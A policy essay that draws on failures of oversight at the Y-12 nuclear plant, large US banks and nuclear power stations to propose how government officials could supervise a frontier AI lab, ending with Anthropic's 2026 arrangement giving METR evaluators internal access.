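The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the building where the complex stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outer wall and beat it with a hammer, but did not get inside. Guards who heard the hammering thought maintenance workers were making the noise, and the first officer to drive up noticed the activists only when they approached his vehicle and surrendered. This account comes from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

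A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months. Department rules required repairs to "critical" equipment to begin within 24 hours, but Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", so their repairs could wait. The Pantex plant in Texas classed its cameras as critical. Another device at Y-12 had a broken feature that would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody could tell the inspector general how long the feature had been broken. When Y-12 staff tested a device, they checked only that it sent a signal.

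Federal officials knew about the repair backlog. They and the contractor's managers received a daily report of all degraded equipment, but neither group worked out whether the faults, taken together, left part of the site exposed.

The federal officials told the inspector general that under the contractor assurance system they "could no longer intervene" to speed up repairs. They believed they had no say as long as the contractor had recorded a fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded. One said the instructions were to make sure the mission got done and not to assess how the contractor did it.

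These officials were explaining their own inaction after an embarrassing failure, so their account may be partly self-serving. But the inspector general recommended that NNSA clarify the field office's authority, which suggests the confusion was real. NNSA could have avoided it at Y-12, without giving up contractor assurance, by applying the rule used at Pantex, where contractors needed federal approval for substitute measures.

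Headquarters knew even less. The site office's quarterly reports relied on the contractor's self-assessments to praise the security systems, and NNSA based its own high ratings on those reports. Two federal offices therefore appeared to have confirmed the contractor's favorable assessments. Senior officials had considered Y-12 one of the better sites in the weapons complex.

An independent inspection in May 2012 had found that Y-12 was highly likely to detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the inspectors had examined only the alarm system. The alarms went off on the night of the break-in, but frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent, and the cameras they needed to check an alarm were broken.

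The government had made some of these problems worse. NNSA had told Y-12 to plan for less security funding, and the guard contractor had responded by cutting patrols. NNSA had also hired one contractor to run the security equipment and another to supply the guards, which divided responsibility for the site's defences.

After the break-in NNSA brought the guards under the main operator. It also gave the operator 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). A different group of companies was running Y-12 by 2014, although the government had invited bids before the break-in. The security problems outlasted the repairs: inspectors caught a compromised guard test soon afterwards, as the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported. Y-12 later spent more than $50 million on security upgrades without developing the integrated way of managing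 them that NNSA required, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, which quotes the inspector general. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group.)

### The case against over-inspection

Soon after the Y-12 break-in, two panels created by Congress argued that the laboratories suffered from too much oversight. One, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, reported in 2014. It called NNSA's oversight "expensive and counterproductive" and repeated contractors' complaint that they had to hire two people to answer each federal overseer's questions. The panel recommended less regulation, fewer field office staff and an end to performance fees.

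If the contractors' complaint held for all 1,800 NNSA staff in GAO's 2024 count, it would mean 3,600 people, or about 6.5 per cent of the contractor workforce. The true figure is probably lower, since many NNSA staff do not oversee a site directly and contractors have a reason to exaggerate the burden. The panel was not a neutral judge either. The Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014) lists several members with ties to the contractors, including Lockheed Martin, which ran Sandia. Mies was a director of a company that helped to run Livermore.

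The national laboratories commission made a similar argument in 2015 with more evidence, having visited all 17 laboratories and collected data on outside assessments of their work. It found that scoring contractors to set their fees encouraged box-ticking, and that almost anyone in the chain of approval could refuse a request but only those at the top could grant it. Its technical volume gives examples of absurd requirements. One contract clause required vending machines to take and dispense $1 coins. A 2006 safety rule still cited the 2005 edition of the national electrical code, so a contractor who followed the latest edition was technically in breach.

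The evidence that all these rules achieved little is weaker than the examples. The Department of Energy volume shows that the department added many safety requirements from the early 2000s, and recorded incidents at the weapons laboratories did not fall significantly. But nobody can know how many incidents would have happened without the new requirements. The count is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because most recorded incidents are ordinary injuries.

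On every visit, laboratory staff told the commissioners that new approval rules discouraged scientists from attending conferences, but the commission's own attendance figures are mixed. Argonne sent 1,969 people to conferences in 2009 and 3,541 in 2014, after the rules took effect. Savannah River's total fell from 900 to 567 over the same period, but budgets also changed. In its technical volume, the commission also acknowledges that the evidence on how much department rules add to building costs is "anecdotal".

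The commission wanted to replace performance fees with fixed ones, and cited the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA laboratory whose staff had welcomed the same change. Charles Elachi, one of the commissioners, was the laboratory's director at the time. Augustine also sat on the commission, so its agreement with his earlier panel is not fully independent. In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, POGO rejected the commission's diagnosis and doubted that the commission's advice would help the most troubled laboratories.

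Still, the commission's complaint is compatible with what happened at Y-12, because the commission asked for lighter rules only where the work was unclassified, non-nuclear and not highly hazardous. The uranium store would have stayed under strict control. The commission also wanted officials to validate what contractors told them. The best example of successful cuts came from the Kansas City Plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts. A pilot scheme there cut requirements from about 160 to 70 by relying on industry standards.

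Nobody has properly measured how much checking is worth its cost. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that the weapons complex had no systematic way of weighing the value of checks against their cost. A government could do better at an AI lab by recording how many staff hours each check takes and what it finds, and dropping any check that takes thousands of hours and never finds anything. It should make exceptions for checks that deter cheating or guard against rare disasters, which may be worth keeping even if they find nothing for years.

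### Reforms and staff losses in 2025 and 2026

NNSA has adopted some of the critics' proposals. In 2022 it proposed ten-year operating contracts without annual award fees, arguing that the fees could set the contractor's profits against national security (Leone, 2022, *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*). GAO reviewed 15 of NNSA's reform proposals in February 2025 and judged six to be at high risk of fraud, waste, abuse or mismanagement. Most of the plans for those six did not fully follow good practice in setting goals, using evidence and monitoring results (ExecutiveGov, 2025).

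The Energy Department has lost many of the staff who oversee its contractors. Its nuclear cleanup office shrank from 1,272 federal staff to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, although it had estimated in 2023 that it needed 1,515, according to the American Nuclear Society. Of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 accepted the government's deferred resignation offer, and about 180 had held jobs that the office considered critical to its mission. GAO found that new recruits at the Hanford site struggled to replace the lost knowledge, the Exchange Monitor reports. NNSA is also short of overseers, and its officials told GAO in 2025 that they expected difficulty finding enough capacity to oversee even the bus plan.

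Simplifying project management is riskier when there are few officials to oversee the work. Legis1 reports that GAO has warned that plans to simplify the management of more than $65 billion in nuclear projects could weaken independent review and delay finding problems. An AI lab changes much faster than a construction project, so an oversight office that lost a third of its staff in two years might no longer understand the systems it was checking.

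### What would carry over to an AI lab

Much of the Energy Department's power comes from ownership, because a contractor cannot bar the government from a building the government owns. Fennmoor owns its buildings, chips and model weights, so officials have only the rights they obtain by contract or law. The government could gain some of the power of an owner by buying the 50,000 chips it pays for and housing them on a government-owned site, where Fennmoor's staff would come to work. It would then control the doors, power meters and network there, but would still have no such control over the other 150,000 chips.

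A performance fee would also be a weaker incentive for Fennmoor than for the operator of Los Alamos, which has no commercial model to sell. Suppose Fennmoor earns $4 billion a year, of which the government pays $1 billion. A performance fee of 3 per cent of the government's share would be $30 million, or 0.75 per cent of Fennmoor's revenue. If releasing a commercial model a month early brought in $100 million, Fennmoor would gain from the early release even if it lost the whole fee.

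The threat to replace the operator is weaker still. Another company took over Rocky Flats at the start of 1990, seven months after the raid, and most of the workforce stayed. If the government dismissed Fennmoor, however, Fennmoor would keep its engineers and the weights. The government could keep a second lab ready to take over, but it would have to pay for that lab's chips and staff in the meantime, and would have two labs to check.

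The commission's idea of rewarding good conduct with freedom transfers more easily to AI labs. The commission wanted laboratories that earned the department's trust to need fewer approvals, and negligent ones to face more frequent milestones until they improved. An AI lab that loses $100 million for every month of delay would value a faster review far more than a $30 million fee. But the trust should be based on what officials have verified rather than on reputation, because Y-12 also had an excellent reputation.

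Contractor assurance can work at an AI lab too. Fennmoor will always have more people and better tools for finding its own faults than the government, so it makes sense to let the lab search first. Officials then need to examine the reported faults as a group. Suppose that 40 of Fennmoor's 2,000 monitoring devices are out of order, and all 40 are in one hall with 6,000 chips. Nobody can tell what those chips are doing, even though only 2 per cent of the devices are out of order. The contract should let officials set a deadline for repairs, and it should require their approval for any substitute.

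Reports to ministers should state who checked each claim. "An official compared the logs with the door records" justifies much more confidence than "Fennmoor says that its access logs are complete", but at Y-12 the two statements would have looked the same by the time they reached headquarters. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, as fee scoring did at the laboratories. A short list of serious questions would help prevent that, especially if officials can look beyond the list when something seems wrong.

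At NNSA's ratio of one official to 31 contractor employees, Fennmoor's 4,000 staff would require about 130 officials. Verification would probably require fewer, since many NNSA staff manage construction and weapons programmes. The bigger difficulty would be finding officials who can understand the lab's work and resist its managers. Bank supervisors have faced the same difficulty for decades, at companies that own their assets and earn their own revenue.

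## How bank examiners work, and what they have missed

A bank examiner is a government supervisor with the right to see a bank's confidential records and question its staff. At the largest banks, teams of examiners spend the whole year on one company. A large American bank, like Fennmoor, can pay its best staff several times what the government pays its examiners.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own them, and its regional Reserve Banks carry out most of the daily supervision. Both agencies therefore supervise a company such as JPMorgan Chase.

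### The right to look

Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. A bank can show examiners its lawyers' confidential advice and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else, which removes a common excuse for refusing to share it. Corruptly obstructing a federal examination of a bank is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

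A contract with Fennmoor could copy the first power but could not create a crime. Existing law partly fills this gap. Anyone who obstructs a federal auditor's work on a company that receives more than $100,000 a year under federal contracts, intending to deceive the government, can be imprisoned for the same five years. The law covers audits and quality inspections, but a court might not extend it to a resident official who asks a question in the canteen, so the contract should specify which of the officials' tasks are audits.

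### A year with a large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017), by Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the bank supervised its biggest firms in the years after the financial crisis. It does not test whether that supervision makes banks safer.

In 2014 each of these firms had its own team of 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, usually joined them. The head of the team dealt with the bank's chief executive and board, while others dealt with the finance chief and the heads of the main businesses. The specialists reported to both the head of the team and a risk department at the Reserve Bank, so each had one boss who was not immersed in that bank.

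The team starts the year by writing a plan that ranks the bank's main risks and lists what it will examine. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities. The bank never sees the plan, so it cannot tidy up only the areas the examiners are about to visit.

Routine monitoring takes up most of the team's time. Examiners may request any report or data the bank produces, and they receive regular reports, some daily and others as rarely as quarterly. They pay special attention to papers written for the bank's own managers and directors, because these show what the decision-makers knew. They can't study everything they receive, so they look mainly for changes. They also meet managers regularly and often ask several of them the same question, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", because conflicting answers may point to a problem.

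When a subject needs a closer look, the team can open a formal examination. Examiners announce it by letter, write down the questions they intend to answer, and request documents. They may test individual transactions to see whether the bank's staff followed the rules. They then present their conclusions at a meeting and send the bank a written report. In 2014, individual examinations took about 13 per cent of the time that New York staff spent on these firms, while routine monitoring and miscellaneous duties took about 60 per cent.

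Examiners sometimes ask several banks the same question at once. The Federal Reserve's annual review of capital (which absorbs a bank's losses) covered 33 firms in 2016. Comparing banks helps because an examiner who has seen ten of them estimate their losses in the same imagined recession can spot an estimate that is implausibly low.

At the end of the year the team proposes ratings, and the committee approves them. Until 2019 the largest holding companies were rated on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. They now receive separate ratings for capital, cash management and governance. The ratings are confidential, but a poor one can stop a bank from buying another bank.

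Examiners can demand that a bank fix problems without waiting for the ratings. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the demands that the largest New York firms received between January 2011 and November 2014. The counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Action | What it requires | Number issued | Average age of those still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | A repair within a reasonable time | 1,340 | 1.7 years |
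| Matter requiring immediate attention | An immediate repair of a serious or repeated fault | 160 | 1.8 years |
| Confidential agreement | A programme of repairs, often with limits on the bank's activities | 20 | 2.3 years |
| Formal action, usually public | Legally binding repairs, with fines or forced sales if the bank fails to make them | 20 | 2.7 years |

Among the matters that banks had resolved, the "immediate" ones took a year on average and the ordinary ones took 1.4 years. Suppose Fennmoor puts a new model into use every four months. If it took 1.4 years to repair its access logs, it would introduce four models in the meantime, and nobody could reliably say who had copied any of them.

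### Missing reports at JPMorgan

In early 2012 a JPMorgan office in London built up a position in credit derivatives (contracts that pay out when borrowers default) so large that rival traders nicknamed one of its staff the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (March 2013) that about 65 OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan at the time. The bank had roughly 260,000 employees, or 4,000 for every OCC examiner, a ratio that would give Fennmoor one examiner.

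Examiners failed partly because they did not see what was happening. The trades were made by the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, and the OCC considered the office low-risk. Its portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Traders hid more than $660 million of losses by overstating the portfolio's value. Early in the year, the OCC stopped receiving several routine reports on the office, and examiners did not ask for them until April, after newspapers had written about the Whale.

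But the examiners had also failed to act on reports from the bank that the office was exceeding its risk limits, which it did more than 330 times in four months. One of those limits applied to "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. When the office exceeded that limit, the bank switched to a new formula that cut the estimate by about half.

JPMorgan frequently pushed back against the OCC. Treasury & Risk (2013) reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, had told executives to stop sending the OCC certain figures on the investment bank's daily profits and losses "because he believed it was too much information". The report cites the Senate subcommittee's interview with the OCC's head examiner at JPMorgan. The bank also blamed a data breach for the halt. Douglas Braunstein, then the finance chief, agreed to resume the reports, and Dimon reportedly raised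 his voice in anger when he found out. The examiner recalled that executives once yelled at his colleagues and called them "stupid". The dispute over figures concerned a different part of the bank from the Whale's office, but the OCC was entitled to the data from the start.

US and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in 2013. The missing reports would have been easy to notice. At Fennmoor, software could alert officials whenever a hall's daily job log hasn't arrived by noon, and the contract could require an explanation the same day.

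### Unexamined complaints at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's branch staff opened accounts customers had not asked for, because managers set sales targets that many staff could not meet honestly. In September 2016 the bank paid a $185 million fine over what authorities believed were as many as 2 million false accounts, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. The bank later raised the estimate to about 3.5 million.

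The examiners had known about the problem for more than six years. In January 2010 they asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bonus scheme. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that examiners looked further into the cause or asked the bank to analyse the risk. One examiner, spending an hour on each complaint, could have read a sample of 70 in less than two weeks.

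The team later planned closer reviews but scaled them back. For 2011 it scheduled a 66-day review of pay below executive level, which could have included a staff survey. Managers replaced it with a 20-day check of how the bank's own auditors covered pay, which reached no conclusion about pay itself. In 2013 examiners planned to test individual complaints but ran short of staff. In January 2014 they wrote to the bank that they had found nothing in the bonus scheme that would encourage aggressive selling, but admitted, "We did not perform transaction testing of allegations." The *Los Angeles Times* had already exposed the sales practices in articles in October and December 2013.

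Formal findings were no more effective. In March 2010 the OCC told Wells Fargo to build a single company-wide system for handling complaints. Examiners postponed their check on progress, then closed the finding in October 2013 although the bank had not finished the work. Anyone who counted open findings in 2014 would have thought the problem was fixed. The examiners had folded it into a broader finding with a deadline of January 2016, and the bank still had not corrected it when the OCC completed its review in April 2017.

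The OCC's reviewers concluded that the team had focused too much on the bank's processes and too little on the information they produced. Examiners checked that the bank's hotline worked, and it did, but the most common type of complaint it received was about sales. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021), by the Treasury's inspector general, notes that some of the bank's employees had alleged potential criminal activity. American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’* reports that the inspector general believed the OCC could have spotted the rise in complaints sooner with an adequate process for reviewing them.

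Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. She had withheld information about the scale of the misconduct from the OCC in 2015, five years after her answer about the 700 complaints. A judge gave her three years' probation and a $100,000 fine. The threat of prison had not made her candid, but the examiners could have read the complaints without her help.

### Slow escalation at Silicon Valley Bank

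Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day. It once had more than $200 billion in assets, and its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the inspector general's review that beSpacific summarises.

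The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, then its own supervisors for failing "to take forceful enough action". Its announcement of the results says supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did too little to make it fix the weaknesses they found.

The details support both criticisms. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations without issuing a formal finding. They understood its shortage of ready cash better. In late 2021 they issued six findings on its cash management, but left its rating in that area at satisfactory. In the summer of 2022 they downgraded its management and began work on a confidential agreement to force repairs, but had not completed it when the bank failed more than six months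 later. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The review partly blames a policy change under earlier Federal Reserve leaders that made supervisors gather more evidence before they acted. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, calls these conclusions the review's most interesting but also "the most nebulous". They depend heavily on what supervisors told interviewers after the failure, and Michael Barr, who led the review, had an interest in blaming his predecessors. Staffing is easier to measure. Between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff fell by 3 per cent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

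At Silicon Valley Bank, a problem was escalated only when someone decided to escalate it. A contract with Fennmoor could instead require that any serious fault still open after 30 days go to the minister automatically, unless an official signs a statement explaining why it should not. An official who wanted to be lenient would then have to leave a record of that decision.

### Evidence that supervision works

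Officials review bank failures, but nobody investigates when an examiner's complaint keeps a bank healthy. To find out whether supervision helps, researchers have looked for banks that received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their condition.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened when savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, lost most of their experienced supervisors. In 1983 their federal regulator moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it. Associations in that region then took more risk, grew faster and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The exact size of the effect is hard to measure, because the region's oil and property slump later in the decade would have ruined some of them anyway. An AI lab might also take more risk if the government lost the officials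 who understood it.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied how extra attention from supervisors affects banks. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive more of the supervisors' time, even if they would be mid-ranked in another district. The researchers compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower because their districts had larger banks. The banks that received more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is evidence against the claim that close supervision always costs a company money, although the study measured ordinary financial risk and did not examine concealment.

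Some bank supervisors are much more lenient than others. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable, so the same bank faces both within a few years and cannot choose when. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two, and found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. States with more lenient examiners also had higher rates of bank failure, so the federal examiners' lower ratings probably reflected real problems, at least in part.

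### Why supervisors go soft

Capture happens when overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee. An examiner may hope for a job at the bank. More subtly, an examiner who spends every working day with clever, confident bankers may begin to see the bank's problems as they do.

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision before the financial crisis. His confidential report described staff who deferred to the banks, sought consensus and feared contradicting their superiors. One interviewee recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Interviews can't show how common the problem was, but the interviewees were criticising their own employer in a report they did not expect to become public.

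GAO's 2019 report *Large Bank Supervision: OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* called for better records of supervisory decisions and firmer control of conflicts of interest. Records are important because a captured examiner leaves few other traces. If the file holds only the final letter to the bank, a reviewer cannot tell that somebody removed a finding from the first draft after a phone call.

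Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, lists ways to resist regulatory capture. Bank supervisors already use most of them. The evidence for these methods is uneven.

Regulators rotate examiners between banks so that they don't grow too comfortable at one. The Federal Reserve limits its teams to five years at one firm, except in special cases. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the heads of the New York teams stayed for only about 2.3 years on average between 2000 and 2014, which leaves little time to learn how a huge bank works. They explain the reasons for rotation but don't test its effect. At an AI lab, a simple compromise would be to stagger the moves so that half the team always has at least a year's experience.

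A cooling-off period delays an examiner's move to the industry. US law makes senior examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they have supervised, and Wills suggests several years. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of banking regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This is better explained by banks hiring regulators for their knowledge of the rules than by banks rewarding leniency. A long ban would also deter recruits, particularly in AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the people who know how to train the largest models. A government that wants a three-year ban should expect to pay former examiners for part of that time.

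Another remedy on Wills's list is to move examiners out of the bank's offices. By 2014, New York teams spent 55 per cent of their hours at the banks, down from about 90 per cent, partly because they could open the banks' systems remotely and partly to make them more independent. But a study by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after regulators closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more and became more likely to fail. The study covers local offices, not desks inside a bank, but it suggests that moving examiners farther away can lose more in information than it gains in independence.

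Giving two agencies overlapping duties makes it harder for a company to win over all its overseers, and the alternating examinations show how much difference a second opinion can make. But the second agency has to do its own work. The OCC later acknowledged that at Wells Fargo it had relied partly on the Federal Reserve's earlier work on bonuses when it should have been testing them itself.

Reviewing several firms helps examiners notice when one firm's routine practice is unusual. A government with a single contractor lab has nothing to compare it with, unless a regulator with powers over the other labs shares what it has learned.

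Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for industry jobs. Concern for the local economy explained more of the leniency, and limited resources explained some. An official at Fennmoor who has no friends there and no plans to leave government could still feel pressure to be lenient, knowing that a harsh report would delay a project the country needs. Neither rotation nor a cooling-off period would remove that pressure.

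### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently narrowed what examiners look for. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed limiting formal findings to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and actual breaches of banking law. The next month the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. If a bank's internal auditors are rated satisfactory, examiners are to rely on them to confirm that the bank has fixed a fault. The Federal Reserve also relaxed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed despite a deficient mark in one of three categories.

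The number of supervisors is falling too. The Federal Reserve planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent, to roughly 350, by the end of 2026. From January 2026, the OCC dropped the examination tasks for community banks that its own policy, not the law, had required at every bank.

Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, argues that examiners had let procedure distract them from the risks that cause banks to fail. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports her argument. Its supervisors had 31 open findings, many about governance and controls, and had still not finished dealing with the interest-rate risk.

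Wells Fargo is a harder case for her. The bank's first refunds for false accounts came to a few million dollars, a trivial sum beside annual profits of more than $20 billion. Under the proposed standard, examiners in 2010 could hardly have called the complaints a material threat to the bank's finances, and they could not have shown a breach of the law without the testing they never did. An AI lab's early faults may look just as small. For example, an engineer's unnecessary access to the weights causes Fennmoor no loss until somebody steals them.

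Relying on internal auditors repeats the arrangement that failed at Y-12, where federal offices relayed the contractor's own favourable assessments. Relying on them can save time on minor faults, but officials should test the repair themselves whenever the fault could have hidden a theft or an undeclared training run.

### Applying the model to AI labs

Wills argues that supervision suits industries where companies know far more than the government and the risks are still uncertain. Legislators would ban developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly gather information and spread good safety practices among labs. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

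Wills recommends supervision cautiously because it gives officials a great deal of discretion. The longer paper would allow it only where no other form of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of that discretion, and supervision could succeed. The drawbacks Wills lists include arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies about what the rules require, and the spread of supervision to less serious subjects.

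In an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, Bennett builds on Wills but thinks people overrate putting officials in company offices. Bennett thinks it matters more that the same people follow one company continuously and can demand any information. They could do much of this remotely and come into the building when they need to examine a model's internals, which also avoids sending copies of the weights outside. Continuous attention matters because a lab may face its worst risks while it is using a new model internally, months before a release would prompt a review. This kind of oversight is expensive, but only a few companies would need it.

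The idea has spread beyond these two writers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes government examinations of AI developers, extra examinations when there is cause for concern, and quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. Anthropic has also drawn the comparison with bank supervision.

A team of the average New York size, about 21 people including specialists, would give Fennmoor one supervisor for every 190 employees. No large bank has nearly as many supervisors per employee, though the nuclear weapons agency's ratio would imply a much larger team of 130 officials. A team of 21 could probably handle routine monitoring and a few deep examinations a year if several members could read training code.

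The comparison is weakest on measurement. Bank examiners have agreed measures of capital and decades of data about which loans go bad, while AI has no settled measure of how dangerous a model is. Bennett concedes this and argues that it strengthens the case for flexible supervisors over fixed rules, since nobody yet knows what the rules should require. That is a fair argument against rigid rules, but it doesn't show that the supervisors would judge well. JPMorgan halved its measured risk by changing a formula, even though examiners had worked with such formulas for years. A lab that designs its own safety tests could lower its measured risk more easily by changing the tests. Supervisors without a measure of their own might then only check whether the lab had followed its procedures, as examiners did at Wells Fargo.

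Most of Fennmoor's six claims are easier to check than that, because they concern facts. Officials don't need an agreed theory of AI risk to compare chip-hours with job records, list everyone who can open the weights, or see how long it took them to learn of an incident. The exception is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. An official who confirms that Fennmoor ran every test in its manual learns very little about whether those tests could have found a hidden objective.

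## Placing officials or evaluators inside an AI lab

Bank examiners mostly study records. Resident officials in weapons factories and nuclear power stations also watch the work, which is closer to what a government would want from a team at Fennmoor.

### Resident officials in factories and power stations

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) manages Pentagon contracts after other offices have signed them. Its staff are based permanently at the largest weapons plants. They watch assembly, test the company's quality checks and compare its progress reports with what they see on the factory floor. They also sign for many finished aircraft and missiles, and the company normally needs that signature to collect its final payment.

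An inspector who finds a fault issues a corrective action request at one of four levels. Workers can fix a Level I fault on the spot, while a Level II request requires the company to find the cause. A Level III request goes to senior managers, and at Level IV the agency recommends a penalty such as suspending payments.

Unlike the officials at Rocky Flats, DCMA's inspectors do not work for the office that needs the weapons delivered. But their findings can take years to have any effect. In 2007 the agency found that Lockheed Martin's Fort Worth plant, which builds the F-35 fighter, fell short on 19 of 32 guidelines for tracking cost and progress. The Pentagon withdrew its approval of the plant's tracking system three years later.

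The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules entitle them to immediate access, equal to that of a regular plant employee, once they have shown identification and met the safety requirements. The plant must give them an office where nobody can overhear them, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. A contract with Fennmoor could copy these terms almost word for word.

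Even with that access, the inspectors missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressurised water.

The resident inspectors had come across several signs of the leak. Workers were changing the filters on an air monitor every day or two instead of about once a month, because boric acid and rust kept clogging them. A fault report that plant staff wrote in 2000 included a photograph of rusty streaks on the vessel lid, and the NRC's inspector general later found that an on-site inspector had received the report. Nobody connected the signs, partly because the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a well-run plant.

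In 2006 the company that ran the plant also admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. In late 2001, staff at NRC headquarters had drafted an order that would have shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that they did this largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. Better residents would have helped, but headquarters would still have had to act on what they found.

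The NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. That may suit a reactor, which changes little in that time. At an AI lab, three or four years would give officials time to learn the work, and most of the systems they first studied would have been replaced by the time they left.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

The closest equivalent at an AI lab uses outside evaluators, not officials. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help criminals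 or competitors. Evaluators are to see this material and publish their own conclusions about the risks.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

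The exclusion of architecture, meaning a model's internal design, would be a problem for a government because the computing power needed to train a model depends partly on its size and design. An official who knows neither can't easily judge whether the chip-hours in a training record are plausible.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to report their findings.

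| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

This is a big change from METR's early work with the labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the labs.

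The first major test of the new terms came within three weeks, in early November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

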